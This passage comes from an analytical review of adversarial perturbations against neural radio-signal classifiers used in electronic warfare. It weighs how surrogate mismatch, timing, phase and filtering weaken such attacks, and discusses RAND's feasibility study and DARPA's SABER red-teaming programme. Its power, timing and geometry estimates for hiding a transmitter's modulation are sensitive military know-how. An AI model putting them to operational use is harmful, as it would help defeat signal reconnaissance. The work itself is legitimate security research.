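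In the conference paper, the surrogate has the same structure as the target and differs only in its training. The team calls this a black-box attack, but by the definitions used here it is a limited-knowledge attack. The attack did about as well as a universal perturbation computed on the target itself with the same limited channel information. Not having the weights therefore weakened the attack only slightly, and most of the loss came from not knowing the channel. The team plots the results only as curves, at an SNR of 10 dB, and gives no exact figure in decibels.

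The journal paper adds a harder test where the surrogate has one more hidden layer of 256 units. At high PNR, the attack using this surrogate did only about as well as one that ignores the channel. In the same team's tests on a signal detector, extra hidden layers had made almost no difference. This supports the earlier explanation that networks can differ more when they separate 11 modulations than when they separate signal from noise.

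Knowing the exact channel helped the attacker more than knowing the exact window. A perturbation built from 40 previously collected windows and the exact channel outperformed the attacks with limited information, including one that used the exact window but only the channel's distribution. The white-box attack that Sadeghi and Larsson designed without a channel had almost no effect at low PNR. A perturbation designed for one receiver's channel had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel, but an attacker who knew both channels and both models could design one perturbation for both receivers.

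The simulation still favored the attacker because the perturbation always arrived in sync with the signal. The published settings also draw the fading factor from a Rayleigh distribution, which gives only a magnitude, although according to both papers the channel changes the phase as well. If the simulated factors were all positive, the perturbation could never arrive with its sign reversed, and the test was easier than real fading.

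### Why a late perturbation can fail

Suppose an attacker computes the ideal perturbation for one window, $r = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, and it arrives $\tau$ samples late. Write $S_\tau$ for a circular shift by $\tau$ samples. To first order, the loss then rises by

$$(S_\tau r)^{\top} g = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_2\, \rho(\tau), \qquad \rho(\tau) = \frac{(S_\tau g)^{\top} g}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

The factor $\rho(\tau)$ measures how closely the gradient resembles a delayed copy of itself. It is 1 when there is no delay. If the gradient's energy is spread evenly over all frequencies, $\rho$ is zero for every nonzero delay, so even a one-sample delay eliminates the first-order effect.

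A universal perturbation fits the gradients of many windows rather than just one. Because the dataset's windows begin at random points in the signal, a shifted copy fits those gradients about as well as the original, which is probably why the universal attack of 2018 survived a random circular shift. If the perturbation is close to a single complex tone, rotating its phase is the same as delaying it, so it should also tolerate an unknown channel phase.

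Zhang and colleagues, who varied the attacker's knowledge in steps, also measured how timing errors affect FGSM. With protocol windows of 512 samples, a shift of one sample weakened the attack a lot, and it kept weakening up to a shift of about 100 samples. Even then, it did more harm than noise of equal power. With the 128-sample windows of RML2016.10a, most of the weakening came within the first ten samples of shift. Beyond that, a weak perturbation ($\varepsilon = 0.001$) was about as harmful as noise, while stronger ones kept more of their effect. They don't say that a surrogate supplied the gradients, so these are probably white-box results.

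They also shifted the perturbation by whole windows, so that each window received the perturbation meant for another. On RML2016.10a, a shift of one window had the full effect, because the dataset stores its windows in random order. On the protocol data, the loss levelled off only after about 50 windows. Those windows start one sample apart, so this is a delay of only about 50 samples.

Zhang and colleagues write that universal perturbations do not tolerate timing shifts of a fraction of a window. But they tested only perturbations made for individual inputs, and the random circular shifts that Sadeghi and Larsson used were also fractions of a window. Both can be right if Zhang and colleagues mean a single burst that arrives late rather than a pattern sent in a continuous loop.

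A transmitter that hides its own signal can keep the perturbation aligned with it, but can't be sure where the eavesdropper's windows start. When Flowers and colleagues shifted the start of the windows by four samples at a PSR of -12 dB, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose by 20%. Each shifted window contained the end of one perturbation and the beginning of the next. Shifts longer than one symbol (eight samples) weakened the attack only slightly more.

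### Transmitting only part of the time

An attacker may also perturb only part of a window, either because it transmits in bursts to avoid detection or because it has to listen first and misses the start. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol tests, FGSM stayed effective with up to about 50 of the 512 samples missing, and with 300 missing it still did more damage than noise of equal power. On RML2016.10a, once more than ten samples were missing, the attack weakened almost in proportion to the number missing.

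The linear approximation predicts this proportional decline. The effect is a sum over samples, so an attacker who sends half of them gets about half the effect. To restore the full effect, the attacker must double the amplitude, which quadruples the power during transmission. Since the attacker transmits only half the time, the average power is twice that of a continuous attack, or 3 dB higher.

Zhang and colleagues also added noise on the path from attacker to receiver and found that the attack remained strong even when the perturbation was weaker than this noise. With the noise as strong as the signal and the perturbation 5 dB below it (a PSR of -5 dB), accuracy was about 20% for both kinds of classifier. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the perturbation had almost a third of the signal's power and the noise did part of the damage, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge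 when they compare it with ordinary jamming. With both the noise and the perturbation 10 dB below the signal, the modulation classifier kept about 40% accuracy.

### Receivers that filter first

A receiver normally filters out frequencies that a signal doesn't use before classifying it. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, measured how this filtering affects a transmitter's attempt to hide its modulation. Their target was a ResNet-18 trained on HisarMod2019.1, a simulated dataset with 26 modulations and 1,024 I/Q pairs per window. They sampled the signals at 200 kHz and applied a filter 135 kHz wide. The table shows the share of correctly classified signals whose label each attack changed, at an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of -20 dB.

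| Attack | Without a filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.0% | 45.3% |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.6% | 44.1% |
| Band-limited PGD | 92.8% | 90.2% |

The filter lowered the FGSM perturbation's power relative to the signal by only 1.6 dB, or about 30%. If the gradient's energy were distributed over frequency like the perturbation's, the perturbation's effect would also fall by about 30%, equivalent to losing about 3 dB of power. But the success rate more than halved, which suggests that the network was especially sensitive to frequencies outside the signal's band.

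The band-limited attack is PGD with two restrictions. It multiplies the gradient by the filter's frequency response at each step, and at the end it keeps the perturbation only at the times where the network's attention is highest. The attack doesn't require the eavesdropper's exact filter, because the transmitter's own bandwidth is known and the eavesdropper has to let that band through. The attack still changed 88% to 90% of the labels across four types of filter and widths from 135 to 155 kHz.

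Keeping a perturbation within a band should also make its timing less critical. Zhang, Fu and colleagues allowed a band of 31 neighbouring frequencies out of 128. For a perturbation spread evenly over that band, $\rho$ is 0.91 after a delay of one sample, 0.66 after two and 0.33 after three. Wen and colleagues did not test delays.

The transmitter in this experiment fully knew the classifier. Wen and colleagues leave unknown classifiers and fading to future work, and the 90% may not hold under those conditions. The spectrum-focused attack of Zhang, Fu and colleagues also kept its energy inside the signal's band, yet it lost more of its effect against unknown networks than FGSM did.

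### Tests beyond simulation

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, report tests in both simulated and physical channels. Instead of attacking one known channel, they look for a perturbation that works under random ones. In the notation of the simple channel model from the beginning, this amounts to

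$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{h_a,\, n}\big[L(\theta,\; h_s x + h_a r + n,\; y)\big],$$

with a limit on the power of $r$. For channels that only add noise, their method combines gradients from many random samples. Rayleigh channels vary much more, so it groups similar samples and optimises a perturbation within each group, presumably because gradients from very different channels would cancel. The purpose is to assess the robustness of a given classifier, so the target was probably known. The abstract doesn't specify whether a radio transmitted the perturbations or a computer added them to received signals, and only a transmission would expose the perturbation itself to the physical channel.

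The hardest test in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (December 2025) used an unknown target, but the researchers added the perturbation at the classifier's input rather than sending it by radio. They describe this as the worst case for the receiver.

The test that reported an 81.7% success rate added the processed perturbation to the processed signal. A real receiver adds the two radio waves first and then processes the sum, which gives a different result when the processing isn't linear. For example, if a spectrogram records the power $|a+b|^2$ of a signal component $a$ and a perturbation component $b$, the power includes the extra term $2\,\mathrm{Re}(a b^*)$. This term depends on the phase difference between $a$ and $b$, which a separate attacker usually can't control. An attacker transmitting over the air may therefore succeed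 less often than in that test.

### Do the losses add up?

If the losses are independent, their effects multiply. Let $\cos\varphi$ describe the match between surrogate and target, $\rho$ the timing, and $\kappa$ the share of the effect that passes the filter. The attacker then needs an extra

$$-20\log_{10}(\cos\varphi) - 20\log_{10}(\rho) - 20\log_{10}(\kappa) \ \text{dB}.$$

Suppose an attack needs 7 dB more power because it was designed on the wrong type of network, as in the protocol tests, another 6 dB because a timing error halves its effect, and another 3 dB because a filter removes 30% of it. The total is 16 dB, so an attack that would work at a PSR of -20 dB with full knowledge now needs -4 dB, or 40% of the signal's power. If its advantage over noise were only the 8 dB that Flowers and colleagues measured, it would lose that advantage.

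The true total loss could be smaller, because a delay spoils high frequencies first and a filter often removes those anyway. Adding the two losses can therefore count the same damage twice. A universal perturbation needs more power at the start but loses less to timing errors. An unknown phase can be worse than any loss measured in decibels, because more power doesn't help a perturbation that arrives with its sign reversed.

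These experiments can't settle the matter, since each imposes only some of the difficulties.

| Experiment | Model | Channel acting on the perturbation | Timing error | Filter | Perturbation sent by radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and colleagues | known | noise or frequency offset | yes | no | no |
| Universal attack through fading | structure known, or one layer different | fading | no | no | no |
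| Zhang and colleagues, timing tests | probably known | none | yes | no | no |
| Wen and colleagues | known | none | no | yes | no |
| Fingerprint study, hardest test | unknown | none | late start | bypassed | no |
| Lu and colleagues | probably known | simulated and physical | not specified | not specified | not specified |

Attacks in which transmitters alter their own signals have come closest to testing the channel, timing errors and filtering together. FIRNet and the attack by Karunaratne and colleagues both ran on real radios, though only the second could learn without the target's gradient. An attacker that learns from a receiver's responses over the air doesn't have to estimate these effects separately, because every response already includes them. But what it learns remains useful only while those conditions stay roughly the same.

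## How realistic are these assumptions in electronic warfare?

In electronic warfare, a signal classifier's label is one input to a military decision, and the attacker often has no contact with the receiver that produces it. How far the experiments apply therefore depends on how the receiver's owner uses the label and what an attacker can learn about a receiver that may never transmit.

### From interception to a decision

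The US Joint Chiefs of Staff list the purposes of electronic support as immediate threat recognition, targeting, planning and the conduct of future operations. According to *Electronic Warfare Components*, an older US Army training text, planners need this information for jamming, deception and targeting. Neither text mentions algorithms, but in a receiver with a neural classifier the sequence would probably look like this:

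1. The receiver scans a band until it finds energy that stands out from the noise.
2. It filters out the neighbouring frequencies, shifts the signal down from its carrier and cuts it into windows.
3. It measures the carrier frequency, bandwidth, symbol rate and duration, and the classifier adds a modulation or protocol label.
4. Direction-finding antennas give a bearing, and bearings from several places give a position.
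5. Software or an analyst compares all of this with records of known emitters.
6. An operator decides whether to report the emitter, keep listening, jam it or pass its position on for an attack. An automated jammer might choose its waveform directly from the label.

A weak perturbation changes the label in step 3 but leaves the carrier frequency and bearing almost unchanged. A wrong label can immediately make an automated jammer use the wrong waveform if it relies on the label alone, while an analyst who weighs the label against the other evidence may only have to check the signal again.

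### Do fielded receivers use neural classifiers?

Public evidence shows automation and research, but doesn't identify a fielded receiver that uses a neural signal classifier. Wen and colleagues, all at China's National University of Defense Technology, write that militaries widely use automatic modulation classification for signal reconnaissance. They don't name any systems, and the term also covers older statistical methods. The Pentagon's research office supported the review by Adesina and colleagues, which suggests interest in the subject but doesn't show that the military uses neural classifiers.

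Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied the question for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They quote 2013 joint doctrine that calls signals intelligence processing "increasingly automated", but they had to invent a "notional" neural system that processed intercepted speech for their own tests. They left out electronic intelligence, partly to keep the report unclassified.

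Automated jamming doesn't require a neural network either. Squad X was a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme to equip small infantry units. According to AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, one of its lessons was that systems can make smart decisions about detecting and attacking enemy signals without AI. Classified receivers may well contain neural classifiers, but an attacker would first have to establish that a particular receiver has one.

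### What could an attacker find out?

A captured receiver would reveal the most. If its captors can read the software, they get the architecture, the weights, the list of classes and the filtering before the classifier, so they can compute a white-box attack. If encryption stops them, they may still be able to feed signals into the receiver and read the labels. The training data are probably stored elsewhere, and the receivers still in service may have been updated with new weights since the capture.

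Published designs are less help to an attacker. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that researchers tend to settle on the same design for a given task, so an attacker who learns of an image-recognition system can be fairly sure that it uses a convolutional network. The same may be true of modulation recognition, but the attacker would still have to guess the window length, the layer sizes and the preprocessing.

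Public datasets contain common modulations, while an interceptor would want to train its classifier on recordings of the emitters it expects to meet. The side that owns those emitters has an advantage because it can record its own signals in any quantity. But it doesn't have the interceptor's recordings of other emitters, which also help determine the classifier's decision boundaries.

An intruder in the owner's computer network might find all of this. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, with such access, a cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a computed perturbation. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.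 An intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to alter the weights or delete the intercepts, and would have little need for a perturbation.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how an attacker's knowledge of the target network affects the attack's success, though they used small photographs rather than radio signals. Their target network classified 73% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. White-box FGSM reduced its accuracy to 8%. Accuracy was 10% when the attacker had the architecture and the training data but not the weights, 15% with only the architecture, 16% with only the training data, and 18% with neither. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor raised the 18% only to 20%.

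Secrecy thus gave the target at most 12 percentage points of protection, which fits poorly with the report's key finding that attacks are difficult because they require a lot of knowledge. CIFAR-10 is very homogeneous, and Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues suggest this as one reason the black-box attack did so well, since the attacker's model may have ended up close to the target's. A radio attacker's data can differ much more from the target's, as the tests with seven positions around an emitter showed.

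### A transmitter that hides its own modulation

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal knows the current input exactly, apart from the noise that the interceptor's receiver adds. The signal and the perturbation also travel the same path, so the interceptor gets

$$z = h\,(x + r) + n,$$

with one channel $h$ for both. If $h$ treats all frequencies in the band alike, the PSR at the interceptor equals the PSR at the transmitter, whatever the distance. The transmitter can't measure $h$ because the interceptor is silent, but it doesn't need $h$ to set the relative strength of the perturbation. It does need to estimate the interceptor's SNR, since noise can undo a weak perturbation.

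The transmitter probably has no access to the interceptor's model, training data or classifier output, and it may not even know whether anyone is listening. Its perturbation stays aligned with its own signal, but not with the windows into which the interceptor divides that signal. It can still use recordings of its own signal to train a surrogate on at least one class that the interceptor wants to recognise.

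*Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (Yuan and Sahay, 2025) tests this situation for a different task, deciding whether a Wi-Fi signal comes from a trusted device. The transmitter computes its perturbation on the friendly receiver's classifier and relies on transfer to fool the eavesdropper. The friendly receiver cooperates with the transmitter and filters out the perturbation. The eavesdropper analyses how the signal's frequencies change over time, and it classified perturbed signals about as well as the friendly receiver did.

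The result shows that an eavesdropper can defeat a perturbation designed for a different kind of input from the one its classifier uses. But the attacker in the test didn't know about the time-frequency defence. An attacker who suspected it could add a time-frequency network to the surrogates, and the result doesn't show how well that attack would work. The eavesdropper was also next to the friendly receiver, so the test didn't cover the case where the two receive the signal in different places.

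### A jammer that protects another transmitter

If a transmitter can't be modified, a separate device can protect it by sending the perturbation. The interceptor's model, training data and output remain unknown, and the perturbation reaches the interceptor through its own unknown channel, different from the signal's.

A friendly transmitter could give the jammer its message in advance, so the jammer may know the classifier's current input. The jammer would know at most the preamble of a transmission from an enemy or a stranger.

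Timing depends on the jammer's distance from the transmitter. If they are $D$ metres apart, the jammer's path to any interceptor is at most $D$ metres longer or shorter than the transmitter's. At a million samples per second, a radio signal travels 300 metres in one sample, so a jammer within 150 metres that shares an accurate clock with the transmitter stays within half a sample of the right timing, wherever the interceptor is. At 20 million samples per second, it would have to be within 7.5 metres for the same accuracy.

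The attack tolerates much less error in the carrier's phase. At 300 MHz the wavelength is one metre, so a half-metre difference between the two paths reverses the perturbation. If the phase is off by an angle $\vartheta$, the first-order effect is multiplied by $\cos\vartheta$, which is at least 0.5 for a third of all angles and negative for half of them. A jammer that doesn't know the interceptor's position can't choose the angle. It could use more power to send a universal perturbation, or let a slight frequency difference shift the phase from window to window so that some windows get a favourable angle. Neither option lets it control the label of a particular window.

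### A radio that shares the spectrum

An attacker can learn much more about a radio that looks for a free channel, because it transmits. The attacker can use its transmissions to estimate the signal path to it, observe it to learn its sensing schedule, and infer some of its decisions from whether it transmits. The attacker can buy the radio if it is a commercial product, and may then be able to extract the model, but would have to capture one that belongs to an opponent's military.

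The attacker doesn't control the signal the radio is sensing and usually can't predict it. This matters mainly when the attacker wants to hide a busy channel, because the attacker then has to cancel that signal.

The next table compares the three cases. Its entries are inferences from who transmits and who cooperates, not observations of real systems.

| Knowledge | Transmitter hiding itself | Jammer protecting another transmitter | Attacker misleading a spectrum-sharing radio |
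|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | lacks, unless it captures a receiver | lacks, unless it captures a receiver | may buy or capture the same model |
| Training data | lacks, but has its own signals | lacks, but a friendly transmitter can supply signals | lacks, but can record similar signals nearby |
| Current input | has, except for the noise | has only if the transmitter shares it | lacks, except for standard preambles |
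| Channels | lacks, but both signals share one | lacks both | can estimate its own path to the radio |
| Timing | aligned with the signal, not with the windows | good only if close and synchronised | can learn the sensing schedule |
| Output | lacks, unless a jammer reacts | lacks, unless a jammer reacts | can infer part of it |

The spectrum-sharing radio is the easiest to study from outside, but it is the least like electronic support, where the receiver normally just listens. The self-protecting transmitter has the most realistic assumptions for attacks on electronic support.

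### The case that the threat is practical

An attacker can reach an interceptor's classifier with an ordinary transmitter, because the interceptor has to accept whatever arrives on the frequency it monitors. To alter the input of most other computer systems, the attacker would have to break in. One broadcast can also reach several interceptors at once, but reaching a receiver doesn't guarantee that the chosen perturbation arrives intact. Adesina and colleagues note that an attack on several receivers has to allow for a different channel to each, and an attacker can't do that for receivers it hasn't found.

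Attackers also need little power in many of the experiments. Almost any transmitter can perturb its own signal at a PSR of -10 dB, but a separate jammer has to produce that ratio at the interceptor. In free space, a jammer three times as far from the interceptor as the protected transmitter has to send 9.5 dB more power than it would at the transmitter's distance. To reach a PSR of -10 dB, it needs about nine tenths of the transmitter's power.

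The best evidence for the threat is that perturbations transfer at all. In the protocol tests, an attacker who guessed the wrong type of network still did more damage than noise, and in the LoRa tests, perturbations made with a surrogate trained on other devices misled the target on most packets. In speaker recognition, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe FAKEBOB, an attack that uses only queries. Its success rate was 34% to 68% when its perturbations transferred to other models and 70% to 100% when they were played over the air. Zhang and colleagues think attacks of this kind "could be approaching operational relevance", but add that the loudspeaker and microphone are typically close together in a quiet room.

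*Detection Tolerant Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification With Deep Learning* (2022), in which the attacker screens its signals before sending them, argues that most attack methods make "overly ideal assumptions" and so create the illusion that deep-learning systems are easy to attack. Wen and colleagues similarly write that perturbations perform far below expectations once they reach the eavesdropper's classifier.

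The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the detection-tolerant method, which trains its surrogate on signals labelled by the remote target. A silent interceptor doesn't reveal its labels to opponents. Defenders of the idealised experiments can reasonably reply that these tests show what the network itself can withstand. A receiver's owner needs to know this because the other obstacles to an attack, such as an unknown position or a secret design, may disappear during a war.

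### The case that it is overstated

An attacker can't confirm that an attack on a silent receiver worked. The U.S. Army's manual on electromagnetic warfare techniques, *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), has a section on measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. In general military use, performance means whether a unit did what it planned, and effectiveness means whether this had the intended result. The attacker can check performance by verifying that it sent the perturbation at the right power. But it can't see the label the interceptor assigned, and if the enemy doesn't respond, the attacker can't tell whether the classifier failed or the enemy chose to wait.

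An operator who uses perturbations as one precaution among several may not need confirmation that they worked, just as the crew of a camouflaged vehicle doesn't need to know who failed to see it. The lack of feedback is a much bigger problem for a commander who wants to send an aircraft through a gap that the perturbation is supposed to open.

Keeping the training data private is another obstacle for an attacker, but it is uncertain how much protection this gives. Withholding the data made little difference in the image experiment and the LoRa tests, but a large difference in the detector tests, where the surrogate's signals came through another channel. An owner can't rely on secrecy without measuring its effect on the actual receiver.

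The other cues in electronic support are harder for an attacker to overcome. A perturbation that hides the modulation doesn't hide the carrier frequency, the bandwidth or the emitter's position. It may not hide the message either. If the perturbation is weak enough for a friendly receiver to decode the signal, an interceptor with a similar SNR could also demodulate it by trying all 11 candidate modulations. Encryption would protect the content with or without the perturbation.

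An interceptor can also combine the labels from many windows. If a transferred perturbation causes a wrong label in 40% of windows, independently of one another, a majority vote over 101 windows is right about 98% of the time. At a million samples per second, 101 windows of 128 samples last only 13 milliseconds. Even with 60% of the labels wrong, the right label would get the most votes if the errors were spread evenly over ten other classes, but not if most of them fell into the same wrong class. The errors may be far from independent, since every window has the same modulation and comes through nearly the same channel. The error rate per window is therefore not enough to determine whether voting would recover the right label.

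Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues calculate that if an attack hides a vehicle in 99% of video frames, a camera running at 30 frames per second still detects it every 3.3 seconds on average. The same reasoning applies to detecting a signal, where a single hit can be enough to alert an operator, but not to naming its modulation, because the interceptor wouldn't know which of its labels was correct.

Several cues can also fail at once. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed. The researchers also assume that people can review only a small part of what military sensors collect. If software discards signals with uninteresting labels, no analyst will check the other cues of a signal that was wrongly given such a label.

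Owners can also update their models. In another RAND test, radar reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimate that software changes can reach the field in hours, after days or weeks of development. An attack may therefore work only once if the owner discovers it, but owners have little reason to look for an attack that makes signals disappear from the results. The new model may not be safer. When the RAND team divided the training data among three models, so that it could replace a stolen one, each model had an accuracy of 10% to 12% under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data.

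### When would an attacker prefer noise?

To jam with noise, an attacker needs to know the frequency, the bandwidth and roughly how much power reaches the receiver. It doesn't need a surrogate model, the current input, the phase or precise timing. Strong enough noise also prevents the interceptor from reading the message, whichever classifier the interceptor uses. The attacker can predict the effect from the power budget, so it depends less on confirmation that the jamming worked.

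Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested a neural network that had to recognise who was speaking in recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared simple interference with a computed perturbation.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Sampling rate reduced by 10% | 32% |

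They conclude that computed perturbations are less effective than traditional methods even in a best case for the attacker. The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. They computed the perturbation to fool a system that transcribes speech and then tested it on one that recognises speakers, so it had to transfer to a different task. They also don't report whether the static and the perturbation had equal power. When they sent the recordings over a real radio link, the received audio was too noisy for automatic transcription with or without a perturbation, so that trial couldn't show whether static or the perturbation was more effective either.

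The sampling-rate result may be the most useful one for a transmitter. A small, simple change to the sampling rate, which people didn't notice, did far more harm than the computed perturbation. Similarly, a transmitter and its receiver could be set to an unusual symbol rate or pulse shape. This might confuse a classifier trained on standard signals without using any power for a perturbation, though the RAND experiment didn't test radio modulations.

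Noise is easier to notice than an adversarial perturbation. If an interceptor has an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation at a PSR of -10 dB doubles the unwanted power, a rise of 3 dB. Flowers and colleagues found that noise had to be 8 dB stronger for the same effect, which would raise the unwanted power by 8.6 dB. In the RAND recordings, a standard statistical analysis clearly separated those with static, lower volume or a changed sampling rate from normal ones, while those with the computed perturbation were much harder to distinguish. A noise jammer also gives the enemy another emitter to locate.

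An attacker with poor knowledge loses much of its advantage over noise. Using the wrong type of surrogate model could by itself eliminate most of an 8 dB advantage.

When a transmitter is hiding its own modulation, noise is a poor substitute for an adversarial perturbation because it also damages the friendly link. A separate jammer would usually do better with noise once fighting has begun and the enemy expects jamming, provided it can avoid disrupting its own side's receivers. Before then, a perturbation is more attractive because visible jamming would give away an operation. Noise or an imitated signal is enough to make an idle channel look busy to a spectrum-sharing radio, but an attacker cannot make a busy channel look idle by adding noise.

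An attacker with a capable transmitter may also prefer to deceive people as well as software. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue that a well-equipped jammer can insert false objects into radar images and mislead both people and software, so using it to fool only the network would make "no operational sense". For electronic support, the equivalent would be a decoy that sends a complete, plausible signal of another type.

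### What have militaries tested?

The RAND report concludes that many attacks that hide objects are operationally infeasible. Its evidence is strongest for cameras. Printed patterns that had nearly eliminated detections in digital tests no longer disrupted detection once the drone flew above about 100 feet. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspects that their results were "likely cherry-picked". The team didn't test a modulation classifier, and distance doesn't make a radio perturbation too small to see, as it does a printed pattern. The report therefore gives a reason to field-test radio attacks, but it doesn't show whether they would work.

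DARPA began planning such tests for other systems in 2025. Its *SABER* programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks military AI to assess it. According to the agency, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories. These statements cover AI in general and come from an agency explaining why it needs a new programme, but they are consistent with the radio experiments.

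The test conditions in DARPA's SABER program are closer to those of war than the conditions in most papers. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access for the planned tests (white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box"). The attacking team gets general information about its target and should be ready to bring its own surrogate. It has to consider several sensors at once, and the organisers will vary how stealthy the attacks must be. They will judge the team by how much it degrades the system and the decisions of the person supervising it, a more relevant measure than the share of wrong labels.

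DARPA (2025) told prospective contractors that the team would combine physical, cyber and electronic warfare techniques with attacks on the AI itself. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says in AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that this is because a system's sensors, data links and surroundings are vulnerable as well as its model. He describes a programme of about two years, with four months of planning, nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles and a similar period with drones.

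BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract to develop techniques and tools for SABER, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates the award to 1 February 2026. If the two years started then, the exercises with ground vehicles would run from June 2026 to about February 2027.

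Even if SABER succeeds, its results would be only indirect evidence about signal classifiers. Its planned targets are vehicles that navigate with cameras, lidar and other sensors, and DARPA names no modulation or protocol classifier among them. The team may use electronic warfare to deliver an attack, but that is different from attacking a network that identifies radio signals.

None of the radio experiments described so far is a field demonstration against an unknown signal classifier. Karunaratne and colleagues came closest with their testbed of eight software-defined radios, in which the receiver answered every attempt. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results from SABER. The programme operates at the Secret level and its contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the lack of public results is weak evidence about whether such attacks work.
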